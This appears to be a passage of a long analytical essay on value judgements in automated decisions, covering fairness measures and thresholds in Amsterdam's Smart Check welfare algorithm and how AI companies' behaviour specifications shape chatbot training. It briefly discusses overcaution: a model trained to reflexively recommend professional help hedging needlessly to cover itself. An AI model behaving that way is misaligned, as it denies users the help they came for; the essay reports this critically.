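People can also describe themselves. Annotators can add a note on how their own background affected a label, which *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) calls reflexive annotation. The people in photographs know their own age and ethnicity better than a stranger in Sofia does, but the team has to be able to contact them. The founder of the Sofia company did not know where the pictures came from or whether the people in them knew the pictures were being used. Self-description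 is also less reliable when someone has a reason to answer falsely, and it would not have told Rotterdam who was committing fraud.

All these remedies depend on annotators feeling free to disagree. Munir and colleagues found that some annotators suppress their own view and guess what the client wants, because they may not get paid otherwise. Increasingly, a model also proposes a label and a person checks it, and people tend to accept a plausible suggestion. A dataset made this way might contain very little disagreement to keep. High agreement between annotators is therefore weak evidence of quality unless the reviewer knows what happened to those who disagreed and whether the annotators saw the model's label first.

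### The case for simple, stable categories

Fixed categories have advantages, although much of this research is critical of them. When a question has a plain factual answer, such as whether a picture contains a bus, a majority vote takes little effort and is usually right. Clear categories also let different annotators label consistently, and let someone unhappy with a decision see which rule applied.

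Detecting discrimination depends even more on categories. To find out whether a system treats women worse, a reviewer has to know which people are women and count them the same way each year. Murray-Rust and colleagues, who are generally critical of the idea of bias, accept that the idea works for decision systems because the law or a protected characteristic can supply an outside standard. Obermeyer's team could expose the hospital algorithm's racial bias only because they had patients' recorded race. The finding about tweets by African Americans also needed a category, though people had applied that one to themselves.

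Very detailed categories can defeat this purpose. If 15 people choose a description and the system flags two of them, the rate is 13%, and one more flag raises it to 20%. Researchers often respond to small numbers by dropping the group, which happened in 42% of the experiments in one study that Munir and colleagues cite. A person who described their identity carefully would then be missing from the fairness check, whereas a broader category would have included them.

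A system can apply a stable category equally to everyone and still be wrong. Murray-Rust and colleagues use the example of websites that require real names. An audit could compare how often a site rejects names from different groups, but it would not test the site's definition of a real name or whether the site needs one. Similarly, an audit of the Sofia labels might find equal error rates for all seven ethnicities without revealing that many people fit none of them.

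It helps to separate the categories used to check a system from those used to make decisions. Rotterdam had good reason to take sex out of its model, but it still needed to know recipients' sex to see whether the new version selected too many women. It could have kept that information in a separate file only auditors could open. An organisation can also let people describe themselves in their own words, then group the answers into a few broad categories for the yearly comparison. If it keeps the original answers and the grouping rule, someone who objects to the groups can redraw them and run the comparison again.

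## Setting the threshold and the measure of fairness

Once a model can score people, someone has to choose the threshold at which the system acts. A welfare office that lowers its threshold will miss fewer applications with serious errors (false negatives), but it will also investigate more people whose applications were in order (false positives). With the same imperfect model, the office can reduce one kind of mistake only by making more of the other, so it has to decide how bad each one is.

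### Deriving a threshold from the costs of error

Suppose a model estimates a probability p that an application needs investigating. Write c_FP for the cost of a needless investigation and c_FN for the cost of a missed case. If the office investigates, there is a 1 − p chance that it is making a mistake, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × c_FN. It should therefore investigate when

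p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP

which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. An office that thinks a missed case is four times as bad as a needless investigation should investigate any case above 20%, and one that thinks the reverse should wait for 80%. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so nobody has to value either mistake in euros.

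*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses this formula to decide which donated kidneys should stay in the normal allocation order. The main results treat wrongly taking a kidney out of that order as half as bad as wrongly keeping it in, which gives a threshold of two-thirds. The researchers also chose seven ratios in advance, with thresholds from 10% to 91%, so a reader who disagrees with the main ratio can look at the results for another.

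Reasonable people can disagree widely about how much worse one error is than the other. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that failing to spot a future reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly marking someone as high-risk. By the formula, a court that accepted the figure of 2.6 would act at a 28% risk, and one that accepted 15 would act at 6%. Given the same facts and the same model, only the second court would act on a defendant's 15% risk.

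A threshold can't be derived without both costs. In one exercise from *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), a language model is given the price of insuring a machine but not the cost of an uninsured breakdown. The correct answer is to report the probability of a breakdown, point out the missing cost and make no decision. A data scientist whose manager asks for "a sensible cut-off" is in much the same position.

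The formula is also a simplification. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning: against false positive rate equality as a measure of fairness*, has decision-makers assign a value to each of the four possible outcomes, including the two kinds of correct decision. For example, if finding an error early saves an applicant from debt, the loss of that benefit counts as part of the harm of missing the error. Long adds that decision-makers may want to avoid risk or give extra weight to people who are already badly off, and that possible violations of rights complicate the weighing. Someone who thinks a needless home visit violates a right may deny that any number of corrected forms makes up for it.

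Many organisations start from their budget instead and investigate a fixed share of people from the top of the list, as Rotterdam did. A cut-off chosen this way still implies a view about how bad a missed case is compared with a needless investigation. If the last person investigated has a 20% chance of having broken the rules, investigating that person makes sense only if a missed case is at least four times as bad.

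### The argument from inductive risk

Long before anyone built these systems, the philosopher of science Richard Rudner made the general point in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. The risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one is called inductive risk.

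Heather Douglas applied the argument in 2000 to decisions during research, such as where to set the standard for statistical significance. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) quotes her example of tests on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Too many false positives make dioxins look more harmful than they are, which leads to overregulation, while too many false negatives lead to underregulation. A laboratory that picks a significance level is choosing between these risks, even if it gives no thought to regulation. Kraemer and colleagues make the same argument about software, using the cut-off for diseased cells as their example.

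One reply is that scientists can report a probability, rather than accept or reject anything, and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. This is good advice for AI projects, because it gives a manager or elected official, rather than the data scientist, the definite task of setting the threshold. But the probability still involves value judgements. If a model gives an application a 60% chance of being "worth investigating", that figure depends on what earlier staff thought was worth investigating.

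### What Amsterdam wanted from Smart Check

Amsterdam faced all these choices when it built Smart Check, an algorithm for screening welfare applications. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that there are few independent evaluations of systems that public bodies use. Amsterdam, however, let journalists examine several versions of its model and ran the journalists' tests on the city's own data.

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the process that Smart Check was meant to improve. A caseworker read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could request bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, said that more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019,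 hoping to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those investigations. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep vulnerable people from falling into debt by having to repay excess assistance, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. A missed error could therefore hurt the applicant as well as the city. This affects the costs in the formula, because applicants stood to lose from both kinds of mistake.

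The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled as "investigation-worthy" or not. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. The city chose a type of model whose scoring people can inspect. Lighthouse Reports' account of its tests, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, gives the threshold as 0.56.

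According to the official Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, three steps came between a score above 0.56 and any loss of benefits: one employee checked whether the case needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision.

### The Participation Council's advice to stop

In autumn 2021 the team presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. In March 2022, after further meetings, the council advised the city to stop.

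According to the city's research website, openresearch.amsterdam, the council thought that using variables such as year of birth to predict unlawful claims was discriminatory. It also objected to processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities, and to the city's use of algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. In its letter, the council put fraud at about 3% of applications and called the algorithm "disproportionate". The 3% figure excludes honest mistakes, which Smart Check also looked for, so it understates how much there was to find.

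The team removed age and other variables that might discriminate, took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, and then carried on. These changes dealt with the council's complaint about particular variables, but no choice of variables could have answered its complaint that screening everyone was out of proportion to the problem. The council gave more weight than the city did to the harm of screening people who had done nothing wrong.

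Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the project and said there was "too much emotion" in the group. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, said its members had wanted to know whether the system would help or harm them. That was a reasonable question, since the project's stated purpose was to help them.

### Four measures of fairness for one model

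The team wanted the model to work equally well for different groups, so it had to choose a measure of "equally well". Lighthouse Reports published the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In the table, a flag is "wrong" if the case did not warrant further investigation.

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging rate | What share of all applicants does the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
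| False discovery rate | What share of its flags are wrong? | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | What share of all applicants does it flag wrongly? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | What share of applicants with nothing to investigate does it flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |

*Results for the original Smart Check model, from Lighthouse Reports.*

The model appears unfair to non-Dutch applicants on three of the measures, but unfair to Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate, because a larger share of the flags against them were wrong. Equal flagging rates are also called statistical parity, and equal false discovery rates are also called predictive parity.

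The city chose to equalise the false positive share, so that each group would carry the same burden of needless investigations. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency. Its concern for people investigated without cause is sensible, but I question whether the false positive share is the best measure of the burden on them. An applicant who has done nothing wrong would want to know how often the model flags such applicants, which is the false positive rate.

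The two measures show different gaps between the groups because the groups have different base rates (the base rate is the share of a group's applications labelled "investigation-worthy"). Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of applicants with nothing to investigate. This is 53% for Dutch applicants (13.70 / 25.86) and 40% for non-Dutch applicants (17.68 / 43.88), so their base rates are about 47% and 60%.

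| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Needed investigation, and the model flagged them | 209 | 354 |
| Needed investigation, but the model missed them | 261 | 243 |
| Did not need it, but the model flagged them | 137 | 177 |
| Did not need it, and the model left them alone | 393 | 226 |

*Approximate numbers, calculated from Lighthouse Reports' percentages.*

Only 403 of the 1,000 people in the non-Dutch group had nothing to investigate. If the city had met its own standard by cutting wrong flags in that group from 177 to 137, the model would still have flagged 34% of those 403, compared with 26% of the Dutch applicants who had nothing to investigate.

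### Why the measures conflict

A better choice of threshold could not have made all these gaps disappear. Chouldechova shows why with an equation that holds for any group and any yes-or-no classification. Let b be the base rate, FDR the false discovery rate, FNR the share of genuine cases that the model misses, and FPR the false positive rate. Then

FPR = [b / (1 − b)] × [FDR / (1 − FDR)] × (1 − FNR)

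The equation only counts people. Multiplying b by (1 − FNR) gives the correct flags per applicant. Multiplying that by FDR / (1 − FDR) turns it into wrong flags per applicant, and dividing by 1 − b gives wrong flags per person with nothing to investigate. With Amsterdam's figures:

Dutch: 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44 ≈ 0.26

Non-Dutch: 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59 ≈ 0.44

Suppose the city gave non-Dutch applicants the same false discovery rate as Dutch applicants and missed the same share of genuine cases in both groups. The false positive rate would then be 43% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch applicants. If the city instead equalised the false discovery rate and the false positive rate, it would miss about 73% of genuine cases among non-Dutch applicants, compared with 56% among Dutch applicants. When base rates differ between groups and the model makes mistakes, at least one of these three measures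 has to differ too.

Chouldechova was responding to a dispute over COMPAS, a score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk score. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings could be true because the groups reoffended at different rates, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants in the data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County. If the score had been equally reliable for both groups and had missed the same share of reoffenders in each, its false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

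The equation rules out equality on every measure at once, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together, and a badly chosen threshold can widen several. The equation therefore does not support Lighthouse Reports' stronger claim that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

The equation also doesn't determine which measure to prefer. Long argues against treating equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. One objection is that equalising the rates may require different thresholds for different groups, because a single threshold will usually produce a higher false positive rate in a group with more high-scoring people. Two applicants with the same risk could then be treated differently because of their nationality. This objection is serious when a score means the same thing for everyone. It is weaker when the labels are biased, because two people with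 the same score may not have the same risk.

Amsterdam's labels were open to this doubt because they came from past investigations, and the city admitted that the labelling was subjective. If the true base rate were 47% in both groups, and staff had wrongly labelled another 127 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the measures would not have to conflict. If the model had also flagged all 127, then 57% of its flags on non-Dutch applicants would have been wrong, not 33%. Nothing published shows that this happened, but fairness tests that used the same labels could not have detected it, as with the hospital's cost algorithm.

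### Reweighting the training data

In May 2022 the team ran the original model on recent applications, and staff reviewed the flagged cases with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

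The team responded by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted more than others. In an invented example, 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants are investigation-worthy. If each investigation-worthy Western case counts as 1.25 cases and each investigation-worthy non-Western case as 0.83, both groups have about 50. The remaining Western cases count as 0.83 each and the remaining non-Western cases as 1.25, which keeps each group's total at about 100. A model trained on this data is less likely to treat features common among non-Western applicants as signs of risk.

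After the city adjusted its weights in these directions, the gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished, but Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. The original model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and after the change they fared even worse by comparison. The city had not checked for this because its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children.

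Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that equal results for migrants overall could hide unequal results for migrant women, or for migrant women in certain postcodes. A team can test some of these combinations of traits, but each one includes fewer people, and correcting the model for one can make results less equal for another.

### The value judgement hidden in 0.56

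Smart Check's 56% threshold is less cautious than it looks, because the model will overestimate the probability that an ordinary applicant is worth investigating. More than half of its training cases were investigation-worthy, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the city's benefit recipients. If the scores were accurate probabilities, acting only above 56% would imply that a needless investigation is about 1.3 times as bad as a missed case.

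We can correct for this with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. Suppose exactly half of the training cases were positive and 7% of real ones are:

odds at a score of 0.56 = 0.56 / 0.44 ≈ 1.27

odds for an average training case = 0.50 / 0.50 = 1

odds for an average real case = 0.07 / 0.93 ≈ 0.075

corrected odds = 1.27 × 0.075 / 1 ≈ 0.096

Odds of 0.096 correspond to a probability of about 9%. By the threshold formula, an office that investigates once the probability reaches 9% treats a missed case as about ten times as bad as a needless investigation.

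This estimate assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities for the training data and that real applicants resemble the training cases apart from the mix of positives and negatives. It also uses the rate at which caseworkers used to flag people, 7%, in place of the share who truly needed investigating. If the true share were 15%, the threshold would correspond to an 18% probability and a ratio of between four and five to one. At 3%, the ratio would be about 25 to one. All these ratios still put more weight on missed cases, which is the opposite of what a threshold of 0.56 suggests.

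A ratio of ten to one has some justification. An employee checked each flag before an investigation began, so some wrong flags did the applicant little harm, while a missed error could lead to a large debt. But the ratio fits poorly with a project meant to reduce needless investigations, and neither Lighthouse Reports nor the city's project summary describes anyone choosing it. Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) proves that changing the share of negative cases in training data can have the same effect as changing the weight given to each kind of mistake. A reviewer who checks the threshold without asking about the training data could therefore miss part of how the mistakes were weighted.

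### What happened in the pilot

The city used Smart Check on real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025), citing the city's final evaluation, reports that the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, or 26%. This is far more than the caseworkers' 7%, although the two figures may not cover quite the same population. Applicants could refuse to let the algorithm process their data, but none did.

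Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The model led to more investigations, but the share of flagged cases that needed one barely changed. Lighthouse suggests the threshold was too low because positive cases were much rarer than in the training data. Raising it would have reduced flags, but would not obviously have removed the new bias.

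The city's evaluation was more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Çapkurt reports that the model was better than staff at picking out cases worth investigating.

These accounts conflict most clearly on false positives. If the model flagged more people and was right about as often as before, the number of wrong flags must have risen. The accounts may differ because the city counted cases after an employee had checked the flags, while Lighthouse counted the flags themselves. The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. Lighthouse says the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, leaving nothing to compare it with, whereas the Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed the same applications. Lighthouse had to rely on totals the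 city calculated, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

The disagreement about bias may be smaller than it looks. Suppose that half of the 1,582 applicants were women and that 60% of the flags were wrong. A 22% difference would then mean about 135 wrong flags for women and 110 for men. Even if the model treated the sexes identically, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so a reversal in the pilot might not last.

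In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. The city council agreed in April 2024. Some of the team had wanted another year of testing. Çapkurt criticises the alderman's standard because nobody can exclude bias with certainty, and argues that the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable and how to minimise the unwanted kinds. De Zwart had given a reason for stopping that does not require such certainty, namely that the city had not shown the algorithm to be useful enough to justify the risk.

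### Going back to caseworkers

Stopping Smart Check meant returning to a process the city had also found to be biased. Before the pilot, the team had tested caseworkers' decisions and found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly investigate women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the withdrawal "a decision to go back to the analog process". Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated and said the Participation Council had always said so.

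The finding about Dutch nationals could mean that caseworkers were quicker to suspect Dutch applicants. It could also mean that investigators were more inclined to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, which would make fewer investigations of non-Dutch people look mistaken. The results of past investigations cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Random checks could give Amsterdam a better estimate of how common errors are in each group and how many its staff miss, because suspicion plays no part in choosing the cases. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not prevent bias, because every human has it. He announced a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by a specific signal. Investigators would still need to judge the randomly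 chosen cases consistently, ideally without knowing the applicant's nationality.

The same checks would have improved Smart Check's threshold, which depended on a base rate that nobody had measured. But they also burden the people selected, most of whom would have done nothing wrong, so a city should keep the sample small and the checks as light as possible.

### Making the choice open to challenge

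A reviewer can ask the person responsible for the programme to complete this sentence: "We would accept up to ___ needless investigations to avoid missing one case." An answer of four implies a threshold of 20%. The data scientist can then use recent cases, instead of the training data, to check whether about 20% of people who score near the threshold turn out to need investigation. If the programme can afford to investigate only people with a much higher risk, the manager should record that the budget determined the threshold.

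The team should publish, for each group, the number of correct flags, wrong flags, missed cases and people correctly left alone. Anyone can calculate all the measures from these counts, including the ones the team did not choose. The team should also state whose complaint its preferred measure is meant to address. Before a pilot, it should decide how large a gap between groups would make it stop the pilot, and how many cases it needs to detect a gap of that size. In Amsterdam, the alderman could then have asked a more useful question than whether the algorithm was certainly free of bias.

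## Writing rules for how language models behave

Amsterdam could express its main choice as a single number, 0.56. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, writes about almost anything and can go wrong in too many ways for one number to cover. Companies therefore describe in ordinary prose how their models should act, in a document called a behaviour specification. Some publish theirs as a "constitution" or "model spec", while others keep an internal content standard. The text affects a model's behaviour only through training, and people must interpret it at several points along the way.

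### One instruction, from document to chatbot

The AI company Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues) gives an example of a rule that could backfire: "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". Suppose a company adopts this rule, and a user writes that her father died three weeks ago and she doesn't know what to say at his funeral.

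Long before that conversation, someone at the company wrote guidelines for the raters who compare the model's answers during training. "Emotional topics" was too vague for a person judging hundreds of answers a week, so the guideline writer told raters to prefer the answer that suggests a counsellor or doctor whenever a user mentions grief, anxiety or low mood. In this first interpretation, the writer had already grouped grief with two possible symptoms of illness.

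The raters interpret the rule next. They see two answers to a message like the one about the funeral. Answers A and B both help with the speech, but B adds that a grief counsellor might help. Some raters follow the guideline literally, while others think its writer cannot have meant it to cover funerals. Such disagreement is common. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to compare and write answers for an early OpenAI system. Those who produced the training comparisons agreed about 73% of the time.

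Suppose seven out of ten raters choose B. The company uses their choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score. The usual formula is:

chance that a rater prefers B to A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of B − score of A))

A 70% chance corresponds to a gap of ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85 points. The raters' choices do not include their reasons, so the reward model could fit the data equally well by learning that bereaved people benefit from a suggestion of counselling or by learning that any answer containing the word "counsellor" is worth an extra 0.85 points.

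Finally, the company adjusts the chatbot to earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. An engineer sets the strength of the penalty, often written β. If the original chatbot was equally likely to give either answer, and training works perfectly, then afterwards:

odds of B against A = (0.7 / 0.3)^(1/β)

When β is 1, the odds are 7 to 3 and the chatbot suggests a counsellor 70% of the time, matching the share of raters who preferred that answer. Lowering β to 0.2 raises the odds to about 69 to 1, so the chatbot suggests a counsellor almost 99% of the time. Three in ten raters thought the suggestion was out of place, but hardly any users then get the answer those raters preferred. The effect resembles a majority vote among annotators, but an engineer may have chosen β to keep training stable, without considering whose view would win.

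Askell and colleagues also worry that a model trained on this rule could come to act like something that "cares more about covering myself than meeting the needs of the person". It might then hedge its answers on other subjects too, such as tax or car repairs. They present this as their current understanding of training, and the constitution describes no experiment that tests it.

A company can replace many of the raters with a model that reads the specification and ranks the answers, a method called AI feedback. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its constitution this way and to produce artificial training examples. AI feedback is cheaper, and one model is usually more consistent than 40 contractors. But if that model misreads "emotional topics", it will make the same mistake in every comparison, with no dissenting raters to reveal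 it.

### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

Askell and colleagues date their constitution 21 January 2026, and it was still the text under discussion in October, when Sibarium (2026) examined the people behind it in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*. OpenAI published the current version of its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026 and announced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The table below also draws on OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), which explains how staff write it, and Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), which summarises the October changes.

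| | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | Amanda Askell wrote most of it, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts | Dozens of employees have written text, and staff from many departments approve changes |
| Main intended reader | Claude | People inside and outside OpenAI |
| Method | Values with explanations, plus a few absolute limits | Ranked rules, most of which developers or users can change |
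| Contested topics | Balanced information by default, generally without volunteering opinions | An objective approach by default, though the model can take a side when asked |
| Outside influence | Comments from external reviewers | Feedback forms, public criticism and surveys |

*The two published specifications in late 2026, from Askell and colleagues, OpenAI and Constantin.*

The difference in method comes from a disagreement about rules. Askell and colleagues grant that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them. They still prefer to cultivate judgement in most cases, because no set of rules can cover every situation, and they keep firm rules mainly for cases where a mistake would be very serious. OpenAI replies that intelligence cannot settle which trade-offs to make. If the only rule were "be helpful and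 safe", the model would decide what to refuse, and people would have no way to debate what it should refuse.

In practice, OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution have moved closer together on this. The October version of the Spec is meant to help models use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares that version with the previous one and nevertheless thinks the contrast between the Spec and the constitution has widened, because the Spec is still built on principles of action and the constitution on character.

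Both companies also keep some rules outside the main document. Anthropic has more specific guidelines on subjects such as medical advice, and these guidelines can reflect commercial, legal or reputational concerns. OpenAI says the Spec leaves out some internal policy distinctions. Someone reviewing a product built on either company's model should ask about the unpublished guidance, especially if the product gives health or legal advice.

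Both companies want their models to be fair to people who disagree on contested topics, but someone first has to decide which topics are contested. Most people would call abortion contested, but not the shape of the Earth. The effects of a minimum wage are harder to classify, because politicians dispute nearly all of them and economists dispute some. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, discussing an earlier version of the Spec, called OpenAI "naive or disingenuous" for implying that important context can be separated from controversy.

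One of OpenAI's examples supports the criticism. A user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer supplies the plan, and the answer marked as a violation begins with ethical questions. The example is clear enough for any rater to apply, but it rests on a judgement that the user's freedom matters more here than smokers' health. There is a reasonable case for not lecturing adults about a legal business, though a doctor might well decide the other way.

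Labeling a value as style can also make it easier to remove. OpenAI described many of its October cuts as retiring style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz points out that the cuts included sections on loving humanity and being curious, and objects that these were never matters of style. He also thinks many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they teach nothing about difficult cases. That complaint is fair by OpenAI's own standard, since the company wrote in March that good examples usually involve a hard request near an important boundary.

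Mowshowitz could make these objections because both versions were public. OpenAI says it has made many changes in response to outside feedback, and in October it asked people where they disagreed with the new balance. Anthropic lets anyone reuse its constitution for any purpose, but that permission doesn't give anyone a say in the next version. In an article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany criticises Anthropic for not also producing a version for ordinary readers, who may find the constitution inaccessible. The constitution is 84 pages long, and Anthropic acknowledges putting precision ahead of accessibility.

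### How Meta approved its chatbot standards

Outsiders can do even less when a specification is internal. In August 2025 Reuters published *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids*, an investigation by Jeff Horwitz into a document called *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. The document ran to more than 200 pages and set out what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training its chatbots. The standards allowed a chatbot to engage a child in romantic or sensual conversation, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed it to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

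Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Their approval is a clear example of legitimation, because it turned one employee's draft sentence about flirting with children into a company rule. A contractor who then marked such an answer as unacceptable would have been making a mistake under that rule.

Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". That may be true, since a large company can easily have contradictory policies. But contractors work from the document they are given, and this one had passed several reviews. Each department might have checked only its own concern, with lawyers looking for liability and engineers checking whether raters could apply the rule, while everyone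 assumed somebody else had considered whether it was right.

The document also stated that its standards did not necessarily describe ideal or even preferable answers. Such minimum standards are useful because raters need to know when an answer is bad enough to reject. But they still affect training, because if a chatbot is never penalized for flirting, training does not discourage it.

US Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the day after the story appeared, and within weeks Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers. Stone told Reuters that Meta had not revised some other passages the reporters had asked about. The company declined to share the updated document, so outsiders could not check what had replaced the old rules.

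### The US government's definition of neutrality

A government can make a judgement official by setting conditions on what it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies purchase. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to be truthful, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless a user asks for them or can readily see them.

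The order's supporters could cite a real failure. In early 2024 Google's Gemini produced images of America's founders and of Vikings with the wrong race or sex, because Google had tuned it to show a range of people without excluding cases where that made no sense. Someone who asks for a historical picture wants an accurate one, and a public agency has good reason to insist on accuracy. The order also leaves companies free to sell other models to private customers.

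Critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argue that the order uses government contracts to impose the administration's own ideology, and that companies may respond by abandoning work that makes their models less biased and more accurate. The order's wording gives them some support, because it names one movement's ideas as dogma and gives no example from the other side, although its general ban on partisan judgements would cover both.

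The two conditions can also conflict. A model that writes equally persuasive essays for and against a policy is neutral in one sense. But if the evidence mostly favours one side, a truthful answer about whether the policy works will please that side more. An agency would have to decide which condition takes priority, and that decision would be another value judgement.

The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 that gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies must write the two principles into new contracts for language models. They must also obtain basic documents about a model and a way for users to report bad answers. The order lets companies show compliance by disclosing material such as specifications and test results without handing over the model. This rewards companies for publishing their rules, and it may be the most useful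 part of the policy, even for people who dislike its definition of neutrality.

### Asking the public to draft the rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tried drawing a chatbot's rules from the public (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). About 1,000 Americans, chosen to reflect the country's mix of age, gender, income and region, proposed rules and voted on each other's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

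The organisers used software called Polis, which groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that every group supports. Its measure of consensus roughly multiplies the groups' levels of agreement. If 90% of one group and 80% of another agree with a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A statement with 95% support in the first group and 30% in the second scores only 0.29, even if the first group is so large that most participants agree with it. This protects a minority big enough to form its own group, but a minority of 2% or 3% may be absorbed into a larger group.

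The researchers combined similar statements and reworded them for use in training. They then trained one model on the resulting constitution and another on Anthropic's own constitution of the time. The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts and values, but the public's version emphasized objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities more. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias on a standard test covering nine social categories. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics and had similar political leanings.

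This is encouraging evidence that a company can use rules drawn from the public without making its model worse. It is weaker evidence that the public controlled the outcome, because Anthropic's researchers and their partners recruited the participants, set the threshold for consensus and reworded the statements. Participants also had to be somewhat familiar with AI, which left out people who might be affected by chatbots without using them.

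For *Collective alignment: public input on our Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to sensitive questions, had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and looked at where the rankings differed. People mostly agreed with the Spec. OpenAI changed some of the Spec's wording in response to the disagreements but did not adopt every proposal. For example, it declined to allow political content tailored to particular people, because of the risk of mass manipulation.

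That refusal may well have been wise, but it shows that participants could only tell OpenAI what they wanted, while OpenAI decided which requests to accept. Ranking finished answers also makes it hard to raise a problem that none of the answers addresses. The bereaved user could say that she preferred answer A to answer B, but not that both were wrong about how her family mourns.

### When models read the same rule differently

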